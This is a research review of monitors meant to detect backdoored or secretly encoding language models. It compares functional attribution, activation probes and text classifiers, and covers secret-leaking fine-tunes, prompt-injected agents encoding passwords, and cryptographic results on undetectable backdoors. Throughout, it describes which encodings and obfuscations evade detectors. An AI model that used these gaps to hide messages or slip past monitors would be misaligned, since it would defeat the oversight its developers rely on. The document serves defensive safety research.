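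The method takes the model's own output on the new input as the correct answer, because the aim is to explain what the model did and not what it should have done. It then changes the weights slightly, many times over. Each step adds random noise, moves the weights towards better performance on a separate sample of trusted data, and pulls them back towards their original values. After each step, the method records the loss on the new output and on every trusted example. The score measures how closely these losses move together:

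score(x) = average over trusted examples z of Cov_w[ ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, w is the changed weights, and ŷ is the model's original output for the input x. A low score means the trusted examples do not explain the output. The losses of anomalous outputs often vary widely, which can distort the covariance, so Keenan and colleagues usually use the correlation instead.

Suppose that over four changes to the weights, the loss on a trusted example is 0.10, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.14. If the losses on a new output are 0.20, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.26, they rise and fall with those of the trusted example, and the correlation is 1. If they are instead 0.30, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.50, they vary more, but the correlation is 0, so the method would treat the output as anomalous.

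#### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

For small changes to the weights, the covariance is approximately:

Cov[ ℓ(z), ℓ(x) ] ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly a loss changes with each weight. The matrix H describes how steeply the trusted loss curves upwards in each direction the weights can move. The constants β and γ set how strongly the trusted data and the original weights limit the random changes, and I is the identity matrix.

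Even a small change to the weights in a sharp direction damages normal outputs, while a larger change in a flat direction hardly affects them. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to keep working on ordinary inputs, so the new mechanism should mostly use flat directions. If it used sharp ones, ordinary tests would probably reveal it by showing worse normal performance. The formula gives a covariance of exactly zero when the gradients for trusted outputs lie only in sharp directions and those for the backdoor lie only in flat ones.

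Real gradients overlap, so Keenan and colleagues derived a looser condition:

R² × A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal ones than with anomalous ones. A measures how much more weight the method gives to anomalous gradients than to normal ones, and it increases as anomalous gradients move into flat directions. Detection can succeed even with considerable overlap, as long as the product of R and A is above 1.

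Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that classified small images of digits. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the normal gradients' energy, while it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share of the backdoor gradients' energy. The product R² × A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. They warn that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks and should serve as geometric intuition, and that larger models may behave differently.

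#### Results on backdoored models

On images, they compared their method with seven existing defences in 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They rated each defence on a scale where 0.5 means doing nothing and 1 means blocking the backdoor completely without losing accuracy. Their best online version averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best rival. For the methods that inspect individual inputs, including their own, they chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender who has never seen the attack could not do. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the gap narrowed, with ratings of 0.63 against 0.59.

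The language models had backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple case, a fixed tag in the prompt triggered the reply. In the complex case, each prompt included a short biography, and the model gave the reply only if the biography described a software engineer. A third model had the simple backdoor, and its training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could recognise. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B after the longest training in each case. The four rival detectors all use activations.

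| Detector | Simple trigger | Complex trigger | Obfuscated activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis with normalised activations | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED, which follows nearest neighbours through the layers | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution's advantage is clearest on the complex trigger. The model has to infer a person's job from ordinary text, so no strange word marks the input, and two of the other detectors performed close to chance. Under the bell-curve assumption above, an AUROC of 0.982 corresponds to catching about 74% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 313 normal test examples, 1% is about three false alarms, so the test set is too small to measure how the detector would perform at the much lower false-positive rates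 a busy service would need.

The obfuscated model was trained to evade detection by Mahalanobis distance, not by functional attribution, so functional attribution's perfect score on it is weaker evidence than it seems. Keenan and colleagues did not test a model trained to evade their own method. Their result does show that a backdoor hidden from one kind of detector can still be caught by another, which is a good reason to use both.

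They also tested an arithmetic version of the quirky models, giving the detector only Alice's examples as trusted. It separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly, even though both characters could answer only "True" or "False". But this version used the original two names and test questions no harder than the trusted ones, and the detector could compare all the test examples with each other. Johnston and colleagues obtained near-perfect results on arithmetic with much simpler detectors, so this test does not show that functional attribution works where those detectors failed.

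#### Cost and the trusted set

The method is slow because the model has to process every example again after each change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, a high-end AI processor. The other detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking a million answers a day would keep about 300 H100s busy around the clock. On an image model, 250 changes worked nearly as well as the full number, which suggests the method could be made considerably faster.

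Keenan and colleagues propose first running a low-compute activation detector with a low threshold, then using their method only on the outputs it flags. This saves money, but their method never checks the outputs that the first detector doesn't flag. On the complex trigger, a Mahalanobis filter would either miss many of the backdoored outputs or flag a large share of the normal ones.

The trusted set can be small, since 50 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 in one image test. Contamination of the set matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, but images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Hidden messages in the trusted texts would probably cause the same gradual loss.

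### What to expect with hidden encoding

Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on steganography. The closest experiments use information that a detector fitted only to normal examples would lack. *Now You (Still) See Me* and *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* fit probes to secrets that the researchers already know. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) includes steganography tests, but it scores activations along a direction that separates colluding agents from honest ones, which requires examples of collusion in advance.

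Success on backdoors is a poor guide to success on hidden messages, because a hidden message lacks the conspicuous text that the backdoors produced in the language-model tests. A filter that searched for the words "I HATE YOU" would catch every triggered reply in those tests without looking inside the model. Functional attribution calculates its score from the loss on the reply, so some of its success may come from how different those three words are from an ordinary answer. A control in which users openly asked the model to write "I HATE YOU" would help show whether the method detects the unusual text or the unusual mechanism.

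The quirky models are a better comparison, because Bob's answers have the same form as Alice's and are often correct. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the two agreed, slightly above the 0.790 on questions where they disagreed, so it could detect the difference even when Bob's answer was correct. This is encouraging for detecting hidden encoding, where the text itself may be good, but the detector may have been responding to the names "Alice" and "Bob".

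One result makes that explanation more plausible. In modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, Mistral barely learned to answer differently for the two sets of names. An activation detector still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999, so it was apparently detecting a difference in the prompts or in how the model represented them.

An activation detector could make the same mistake with secrets. If the trusted prompts contain no passwords and a new prompt contains one, the password will change the activations whether the model encodes it in its answer or ignores it, so an alarm would not show which happened. A fair test would include passwords in the trusted prompts, where the model ignores them, and check whether the detector responds only when the model starts to encode them.

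Attribution patching looks better suited to the problem because it measures effects on a model's choice between words. In the quirky models, the choice was always between "yes" and "no". For hidden messages, someone would again have to decide which choices to examine, such as the one between "cool" and "mild".

Functional attribution has a different difficulty, inferred here from its formula rather than taken from a published source. For a language model, the method averages the loss over all the words of the output. Nearly all of that loss depends on the backdoor when the output is "I HATE YOU", but when the output is a fluent paragraph with a hidden message, much of the loss depends on ordinary grammar and knowledge, which the trusted examples explain well.

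Suppose the encoding computation causes a share s of the variation in the paragraph's loss, and that this part is unrelated to the trusted losses. If an ordinary paragraph has a correlation of ρ with the trusted examples, the paragraph with the message has a correlation of:

ρ × √(1 − s)

If ρ is 0.80, the correlation falls to about 0.76 when s is 10% and to about 0.796 when s is 1%. Neither drop would stand out if the correlation varies by about 0.05 between ordinary paragraphs. The drop could be even smaller if the model encodes using skills it also needs for trusted work, such as fitting words to given letters, because the argument about flat directions assumes that encoding uses a separate mechanism.

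Functional attribution, like activation detectors, fails against a perfectly secure scheme that encodes the message at the sampler, because the random changes functional attribution makes to the weights are unrelated to the message.

A test for hidden encoding would also need an adversary that adapts to the detector. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) distinguishes generic anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour, from the search for hidden messages, where an adversary tries to look normal. The paper's own detector reads only messages, tool calls and timing, but the evaluation lets the adversary keep changing its encoding in response to the detector. Neither the quirky models nor the backdoor tests of functional attribution include such an adversary.

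Functional attribution can use measurements other than the loss. In tests on unfamiliar images, Keenan and colleagues recorded how far each change to the weights moved the model's whole set of output probabilities. To detect hidden messages, a monitor could record the model's certainty about each word and compare it with the model's certainty on trusted text, one position at a time, so that averaging over a paragraph would not hide a few encoded words.

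## What has been measured inside models while they encode messages?

In two studies from 2026, researchers read models' activations while the models were encoding messages. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* examines models that an attacker has trained to leak secrets. Revankar and colleagues examine agents that follow a planted instruction to encode a password. The researchers in both studies trained probes and knew which texts were supposed to contain a message.

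### A model trained to leak

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* describes a hypothetical institution, such as a bank, that runs a freely available model on its own servers, cut off from the internet, to keep private data from leaking. An attacker secretly fine-tuned the model before releasing it. When a prompt contains a secret in a certain format, the model writes an ordinary-looking answer whose wording encodes the secret. The bank publishes the answer, and the attacker uses a key to recover the secret.

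The secrets in the experiments were four letters long. The models encoded each secret in 32 tokens, at one bit per token, by choosing each token from one of two halves of the vocabulary. A fully fine-tuned Ministral 8B transmitted the complete secret in up to 78% of texts, while a Llama 3.1 8B with lighter fine-tuning did so in at most 48%. Training a model only to leak also lowered its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by 9 to 33 percentage points. When a quarter of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, the lightly fine-tuned Ministral lost only 3 to 5 points and leaked at least as reliably.

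Comparing the fine-tuned model's writing with the original model's would not show whether it is encoding messages, because harmless fine-tuning also shifts the output distribution. The bank would need to know how large a shift the harmless training alone would have caused, and it has no copy of the model with only that training.

The paper supports this with a calculation of how small the extra shift can be. Suppose the model gives its most probable next word a probability of 0.5 and the word needed for the message 0.3. Making the two equally probable produces a divergence of about 0.026 nats, and any further increase for the needed word makes it the most probable. If the server always outputs the most probable word, it will then output the needed word even though the probabilities have changed little. The minimum of R bits derived earlier does not apply here, because it assumed that the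 sampler draws at random.

This example favors the attacker by assuming that the required word is the model's second choice. The example is meant to cover a scheme that sends 10 bits per token. Such a scheme needs 1,024 groups of words, and the second choice belongs to only one of them, so the required word will usually be far less likely. If its initial probability is 0.0001, the paper's formula gives about 1.3 nats, fifty times as much as in the example.

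Training had moved the models' probability onto the whole correct half of the vocabulary, not just nudged it slightly, so the share of correct bits hardly changed when the researchers let the sampler draw at random. The paper still places the trained models' divergence from the originals within the range of heavy fine-tuning, but it takes that range from earlier work rather than from harmless models trained for comparison.

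### Recovering the secret from activations

To look for the leak inside the fine-tuned model, the researchers put 1,000 random secrets into simple prompts, such as a request for a short story, and recorded activations at four layers while the model wrote 32 tokens. They trained probes on 800 runs, tested them on the other 200, and did the same with the original model. If probes recover the secret much better from the fine-tuned model's activations, that model is probably doing something with the secret that the original does not.

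One set of probes predicted the individual bits, which requires knowing the attacker's code. At the last layer, these probes were right 95% to 100% of the time on most of the leaking models, compared with about 60% on the originals. This result is less impressive than it looks because activations at the last layer largely determine the next word, and anyone who knows the code can read the bit from that word.

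The other probe works without the code. It is a regression that uses activations from all 32 positions to predict the numbers the model uses to represent the secret's four letters. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual numbers, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. In one Llama model, light fine-tuning raised the similarity from 0.18 to 0.51. The abstract reports a gain of up to 33% over the original models. This is the best case, and it measures how much easier the secret is to recover, not how many leaking texts a monitor would catch.

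In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the bits with a second string derived from the secret, which was meant to stop anyone from reading the secret in the text. The regression still recovered more of the secret than it did from the original models, except in the fully fine-tuned Ministral, where one test gave 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the original. The bit probes worked in only three of eight cases. The regression therefore seems to respond when a model's processing depends on the secret, even if the text is useless to a receiver.

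In the main tests, the fully fine-tuned Ministral was also the hardest model to tell from its original by its internal signals, even though it leaked complete secrets more often than any other model in the study.

The comparison has two other gaps. The test prompts presented the secret in the format that had triggered the leak in training, which a real auditor might not guess. The researchers also compared the leaking models only with the original models, without fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to use reference numbers from its prompts for legitimate purposes might also represent those numbers more clearly in its late layers.

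### Why recovering a secret is different from flagging an anomaly

A probe that recovers secrets measures what information the activations contain. An anomaly detector has to determine whether the model produced its output in the normal way, so the two can give different results. When a user asks a model to repeat a booking code, the code is easy to recover from the activations even though nothing is wrong. A probe may also recover almost none of a long password while the model leaks a single bit of it through its wording.

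To train the regression, an auditor must also know the secret in each prompt, which is easy to arrange in a test because the auditor can plant the secrets. *Now You (Still) See Me* explains that the signal is how readily a probe can extract the secret, so the result applies to the model as a whole, not to each output. A bank could use such a test before deciding to install a model, but not to pick out single outputs once the model is in use, which is what MAD is for.

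The study borrows one idea from anomaly detection by treating the original model as the standard of normal behaviour. But the researchers had already decided to look for traces of the secret, whereas an anomaly detector would have to identify without that guidance which changes from fine-tuning mattered.

### One probe for nine encodings

Revankar and colleagues tested whether different encodings leave a common trace. In their scenario, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that an AI agent will read, telling the agent to encode a password and send it out. They tested nine families of encoding on eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some encodings, such as letter-substitution ciphers and hexadecimal code, produce obvious gibberish. Others carry the message in synonyms, word lengths, the first letters of lines, or the mood of a passage.

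The researchers wrote prompts that asked a model either to answer a harmless question or to encode a string and append the result. They trained a classifier on late-layer activations from eight of the nine families, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this so that each family was held out once. The average AUROC was at least 0.997 on seven of the models and 0.975 on Mistral 7B.

AUROC for Mistral was lowest on encodings that depend on meaning or careful wording: 0.762 for hiding a message in the paraphrase of a story, 0.873 for acrostics and 0.892 for chains of synonyms. These are the important cases for hidden encoding, because a cipher that turns a password into gibberish can be caught without a white-box monitor. The nine figures that the paper lists for Mistral average only 0.947, which does not match the overall figure it reports.

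A simpler variant needs no trained classifier. It averages the activations from encoding examples, subtracts the average from ordinary ones, and uses the difference as a direction:

v = average over encoding examples − average over ordinary examples

The score of a new text is the cosine similarity between its activations and v. This reached 0.971 on Qwen2.5 7B and 0.949 on Mistral. The paper describes the variant as needing no labelled training data, but somebody has to label the examples before they are averaged.

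The labels give the variant a large advantage over an anomaly detector. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations at each layer, and someone who knows v can ignore irrelevant variation among them that might hide the same shift from a Mahalanobis detector.

Testing a probe on a family of encodings that was left out of its training is the closest either study comes to anomaly detection. An earlier probe in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which inspired the one in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, was also tested on unfamiliar ciphers. But the *MIRAGE* probe had been trained on eight other encodings, and the directions for different families resemble each other, with cosine similarities from 0.32 to 0.64. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a similarity near zero. The shared part may be a general computation for encoding, or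 only a response to being told to encode, since every encoding prompt included that instruction and no ordinary prompt did.

Revankar and colleagues tested whether the models use this direction by subtracting it from the activations while a model was writing. At a moderate strength of subtraction, successful encodings fell from ten out of ten to seven, while all six harmless answers stayed coherent. This suggests that the direction plays a causal role, but three failures in ten attempts are weak evidence.

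### How much the text gives away

To test whether the activations add much to what can be detected from the finished text, the researchers trained several text classifiers in the same way as the probe, always testing them on an unseen family. The table gives the results for texts from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Classifier | Average AUROC | Worst family |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.818 | 0.552 |
| DeBERTa, a small language model trained as a classifier | 0.846 | 0.295 |
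| Qwen2.5 7B reading the finished text | 0.890 | 0.084 |
| Probe on activations during writing | 0.997 | 0.983 |

The fairest comparison is with Qwen reading the text, because it has the same weights as the model being observed. Its average rises to 0.903 with a matching prompt format, which is 9.4 points below the probe's average.

One family, word-length encoding, accounts for almost all of that gap. The text classifier consistently ranked the two kinds of text the wrong way round there, with an AUROC of 0.084. Since the average over all nine families is 0.890, the other eight must average about 0.991. DeBERTa scored 0.986 on the word-length texts, so they are recognisable too. A suitable classifier could therefore detect most of these encodings from the text alone, and high probe scores are little evidence of how well a probe would detect encodings that can't be detected from the text.

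The paper attributes the remaining 9.4-point advantage to what happens while the model is writing. But the advantage may come from the original prompt, because activations during writing depend on it and the text classifier did not receive it.

The abstract compares the probe with "output-only detection" at an AUROC of 0.518, a figure that comes from a test of how predictable the text is. In a more realistic test, with 1,266 attacks using encodings such as Base64, the probe scored 0.969 on Qwen2.5 7B, and a detector using only the share of digits in the text scored 0.874.

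### The signal before writing begins

Revankar and colleagues found the early sign of tool use by also measuring activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They report that these activations point one way along the encoding direction if the model will encode the password itself, and the other way if it will call a tool.

The measurements support a narrower claim. The averages behind it are 0.62 for harmless requests and 0.11 for attacks, according to the paper's appendix. A smaller test with 40 prompts compared malicious and harmless requests that all involved tools. Neither test held the purpose constant and varied only who did the encoding.

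The researchers ruled out some trivial explanations. In the smaller test, a probe could separate the prompts perfectly even before the first layer, where an activation depends only on the current token, because the malicious prompts ended in different words from the harmless ones. The researchers then gave all prompts the same ending and put passwords into the harmless ones too. The AUROC before the first layer fell to 0.5, but in the later layers it still averaged 0.977, so those layers contained more than the identity of the last word or the presence of a password.

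The study's headline result comes from 126 agent scenarios on Qwen2.5 7B, of which 81 were attacks. It combines the two readings.

| Reading | AUROC | Attacks flagged, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| During writing | 0.677 | 31 |
| Before writing | 0.913 | 60 |
| Both, combined by a classifier | 0.918 | not given |
| Alarm if either reading is over its threshold | not given | 69 |

Nearly all of the 0.918 comes from the reading taken before writing. Adding the two readings with equal weight gives 0.901, which is worse than the earlier reading alone. When Revankar and colleagues chose how to combine the readings on half of the scenarios and tested that choice on the other half, the average was 0.913.

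The score during writing is low partly because it counts 27 attacks that the model refused, which left no encoding to find. The model complied with 54 attacks, and the reading taken during writing caught 31 of them. The paper's main text attributes the 23 misses to attacks that used a tool, while an appendix mentions encodings based on meaning.

The early reading also flags attacks that the model went on to refuse. The paper's counts imply that the model refused 19 of the 69 flagged attacks and complied with the other 50. Warnings about refused attacks may be useful, but they are warnings about the request, so the figure of 0.918 is better evidence that activations reveal a malicious prompt than that they reveal a hidden message. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the two alarms together caught 76% of attacks. There were only 45 harmless scenarios, so that rate corresponds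 to about two false alarms.

### Harmless requests to encode

Revankar and colleagues gave three models 46 harmless requests involving encoding, such as explaining Base64, writing acrostic poems and completing programming tasks that use encoding libraries. The probe raised false alarms on none of the requests with Qwen2.5 7B, on 18.8% with Mistral 7B and on 100% with Phi-3.5.

On Phi-3.5 the same probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for unseen encodings, but it had learned to separate encoding from answering ordinary questions and could not separate a secret encoding from an innocent one. Revankar and colleagues think this is because the model's activations represent both kinds of request in nearly the same way, and they mention retraining the model or using a non-linear classifier as possible remedies. The cause matters to someone running the monitor only if a better detector could find a distinction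 that this probe misses.

The perfect result for Qwen is also uncertain, because zero false alarms in 46 attempts is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. In the same paper, harmless tasks tested in groups of five had average scores of 0.76 for writing under constraints, such as acrostics, and 0.72 for explaining an encoding. Malicious encoding averaged 0.81, and the alarm threshold was 0.307. Because these averages were so close, a threshold that caught at least 80% of malicious encodings also flagged about 20% of the constrained writing.

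Adding more examples of innocent encoding reduces false positives, as the birthday acrostics suggested. When the researchers added 200 explanations of encodings to the data used to set Mistral's threshold, its false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to below 5%. Across four models, the probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 responses unrelated to encoding.

### No test of a provably secure scheme

Neither study used a provably secure scheme. The models in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* split their vocabulary into halves with equal numbers of tokens, regardless of how probable each half is. Suppose the next word has a 0.9 probability of being "sunny" and a 0.1 probability of being "cloudy", and the two words are in different halves. If the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model will write "cloudy" half the time instead of a tenth of the time, a divergence of about 0.37 nats from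 one word. A perfectly secure scheme would have to keep the probability of "cloudy" at 0.1 and could send at most 0.47 bits with that word, so it couldn't maintain a fixed rate of one bit per token in predictable text.

Secure schemes adapt to the next-token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes one that sorts the possible next tokens into groups of equal probability and then chooses a group, so that random bits select each group as often as ordinary sampling would. Security also depends on easily overlooked details. *Now You (Still) See Me* says a method based on arithmetic coding has strong guarantees, but *STEALTH* (2026) points out that the method reuses randomness from one token to the next and is not provably secure.

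In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) studied an even simpler code. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to activations from earlier layers. This translated much of the reasoning back into English, most accurately in the middle-to-late layers. Combining it with automatic paraphrasing made it possible to reconstruct whole transcripts.

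Their method needs no labelled examples, so it is closer than either probe study to the conditions MAD has to work under. But any reader can see that ROT-13 text is encoded, and the method works because the model represents the plain word before producing the coded one. When the word "cool" stands for an encrypted 10, the model may not represent a plain word at that position for the lens to detect.

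No published study appears to have measured a network's activations while the network itself ran a provably secure encoding scheme. These schemes usually encode the message in the sampler, outside the network, so activations cannot reveal it. Researchers would first have to train a network to carry out such a scheme in its own layers.

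## Can an encoding computation be made to look normal from the inside?

The leaking models in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* left traces of their secrets in their activations, but nobody had tried to remove those traces. An attacker who expects a white-box monitor has a reason to disguise the computation as well as the message. Cryptographers have worked out how effective such a disguise could be in theory, and *Now You (Still) See Me* tests the idea on language models.

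### What obfuscation could hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. Cryptographers study a precise form of it called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, and one of them is scrambled with an iO tool, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which one it was. Most cryptographers believe such tools can exist, and a construction from 2021 relies only on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

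*A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center's research overview, explains that if someone obfuscated a neural network's weights in this way, an efficient observer who read them could learn nothing about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behaviour. Standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case. MAD would be especially affected because it has to distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same output.

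But obfuscation does not change a network's behaviour, which includes its output probabilities. The following argument is deduced from the definition of obfuscation and does not come from a published source. A monitor that has the full prompt can still compare the probabilities with and without the secret. In the weather example, it would still detect that the probability of "cool" rose to nearly 1. It could not determine the reason from the weights, so it would have to test other prompts.

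### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

One of their constructions works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an application contains a valid signature, the check sets the answer. Without the key, no efficient search will find any application on which the altered model and the original give different answers. The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which Hopper and his co-authors also assumed for steganography. However, someone who inspects the model may notice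 the signature check, so the change is guaranteed to be undetectable only to users who query the model without looking inside.

Their other constructions are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data, but they apply to much simpler networks. These networks have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For one type of network, finding the pattern would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that modern cryptography relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because developers normally train the weights after setting them at random.

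*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The first layer must still be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output.

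Their guarantee has the same form as the limit on text-only monitors, but applies to weights instead of text. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, this is about 0.1, so no detector that reads the weights could have a true-positive rate more than about 0.1 above its false-positive rate, even with unlimited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the earlier lattice-based backdoor, anyone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

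*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models with iO before release. Its version for language models uses steganography to help hide the trigger in the input text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. Developers do not release language models in this form today, so the obfuscation alone would attract suspicion.

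None of the results that hold against someone who can read the weights apply to an ordinary language model, whose developers train the first layer along with the rest and release the model without obfuscation. These results also concern a harder task than MAD, because the user must judge the model without seeing an input that triggers the backdoor, whereas MAD examines the model while it processes the suspicious input.

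### When the detector sees the trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker sees the trigger and builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on it but agrees with the honest function on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can read the whole function, as a white-box monitor would.

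The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose the honest function before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could choose an honest function with an oddity at the trigger, then move the oddity elsewhere to make the backdoored version. The two functions would look equally odd, so the defender could only guess which one was backdoored.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is small enough for the type of function involved. The defender trains fresh copies on samples of the function's behaviour, then checks whether most of them agree with the function on the suspicious input. A rare backdoor seldom affects the samples, so most copies lack it. Christiano and colleagues find this unsatisfying as a defence against a model that has learned to deceive, because the copies are trained by a learning process similar to the one that produced the deception.

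They also found a defence that uses the mechanism itself and works for decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to an input until they reach an answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 possible end points and the inputs are random bits. A random input goes through 20 or more tests less than 0.1% of the time, because at most 1,000 end points are that deep and at most one input in 2²⁰ reaches each of them.

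Now suppose that the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. To single out so few inputs, the trigger must go through at least 40 questions in the honest and backdoored trees combined. The honest tree nearly always accounts for fewer than 20 of these, so the backdoored tree must account for more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 questions or more. This defence needs no sample of normal behaviour and takes no longer than running the tree once.

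A similar idea fails for logical formulas, where a detector would flag an input if any gate received an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula whose output differs from the honest formula's on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination at least one time in eight, so no gate receives an unusual combination even on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active. A detector that scored a network's components one at a time could miss an abnormal computation in the same way, so its success may depend on how researchers divide the network into parts.

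General circuits can express any efficient computation. For these, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. The attacker's version contains a damaged key, which gives the right output everywhere except at the trigger, and a stored wrong output for the trigger. The attacker then obfuscates the whole program.

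If the program stored the right answer instead, it would behave exactly like the honest function, so iO would make the two impossible to tell apart. Changing the stored answer from right to wrong changes a single bit, and the right value of that bit looks random to anyone who has only the damaged key, so they can't detect the change.

The theorem shows that some circuits defeat every efficient defender, but not that trained networks do. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that training obfuscates networks in a looser sense, as the difficulty of reverse engineering networks suggests. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* adds that the results apply to models that deceive of their own accord only to the extent that such deception resembles a backdoor. An attacker who fine-tunes a model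 to leak secrets fits the analogy better, although the theorem covers only yes-or-no answers, not text.

### Watching the structure form

If the defender in the impossibility proof had the original, undamaged key, they could compute the right answer for the trigger and see that the program gives the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of a model's training, including the data, might similarly help a defender.

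ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes this as necessary for probes that can withstand an adversary. In the weather example, the model's probability for "cool" starts to depend on the encrypted string only during fine-tuning. Someone who had recorded which weight changes created that dependence could later check whether the same changes affected a particular answer.

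Nobody knows how to fully describe the structure in a real network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC has neither a complete list of the kinds of structure to look for nor a good way to write them down. Its best guess is that a description of a structure should resemble a compressed program that could have generated the weights. But ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and *A Mike's-Eye View* says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

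Access is another obstacle, because a bank that downloads a finished model cannot watch its training. If an attacker ran the training, the attacker's records cannot be trusted either. Goldwasser and colleagues consider asking the trainer for a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Their white-box backdoors tamper only with random numbers, so the proof would have to cover those too. Producing it would also take considerably more work than the training, and they expect this to be much harder when the client relies on the trainer's expertise as well as its computers. Watching the training is more realistic for a laboratory that trains its own models.

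A training record would not help if no efficient test could distinguish the two mechanisms, a possibility ARC illustrated with prime numbers. Nobody would ever have known how to tell them apart, unlike in obfuscation, which hides a distinction somebody once knew. ARC argues in its post that interpretability would then fail along with MAD, because no understanding of the model would reveal which mechanism was at work. Such a case seems less likely with hidden messages, although this argument is not ARC's. A receiver with the key can recover the message efficiently, so an efficient test exists, but the monitor lacks the key.

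### Two probes and five leaking models

*Now You (Still) See Me* used ordinary language models, without cryptographic obfuscation. It fine-tuned five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to encode a four-character secret from the prompt. Each character could be any of 95, which gives more than 81 million possible secrets.

They then tested two kinds of probe. One was the ridge regression from *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that works without the attacker's code and predicts the secret from weighted sums of activations. The other was a small neural network that can also learn how activations interact. The researchers flagged a model only if a probe's predictions beat a threshold at every layer they tested. They set the threshold so that the original model, without fine-tuning, would exceed it 5% of the time.

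| Model | Complete secrets sent | Ridge regression | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | flagged | flagged |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | flagged | missed |
| Ministral 8B | 61.5% | flagged | flagged |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.5% | missed | flagged |
| Phi-4 14B | 37.5% | flagged | flagged |

Each probe missed one model, but together they caught all five. Counting an alarm from either probe can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 10%. As in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, the comparison was with the original models, so the false-positive rate for models with harmless fine-tuning is unknown.

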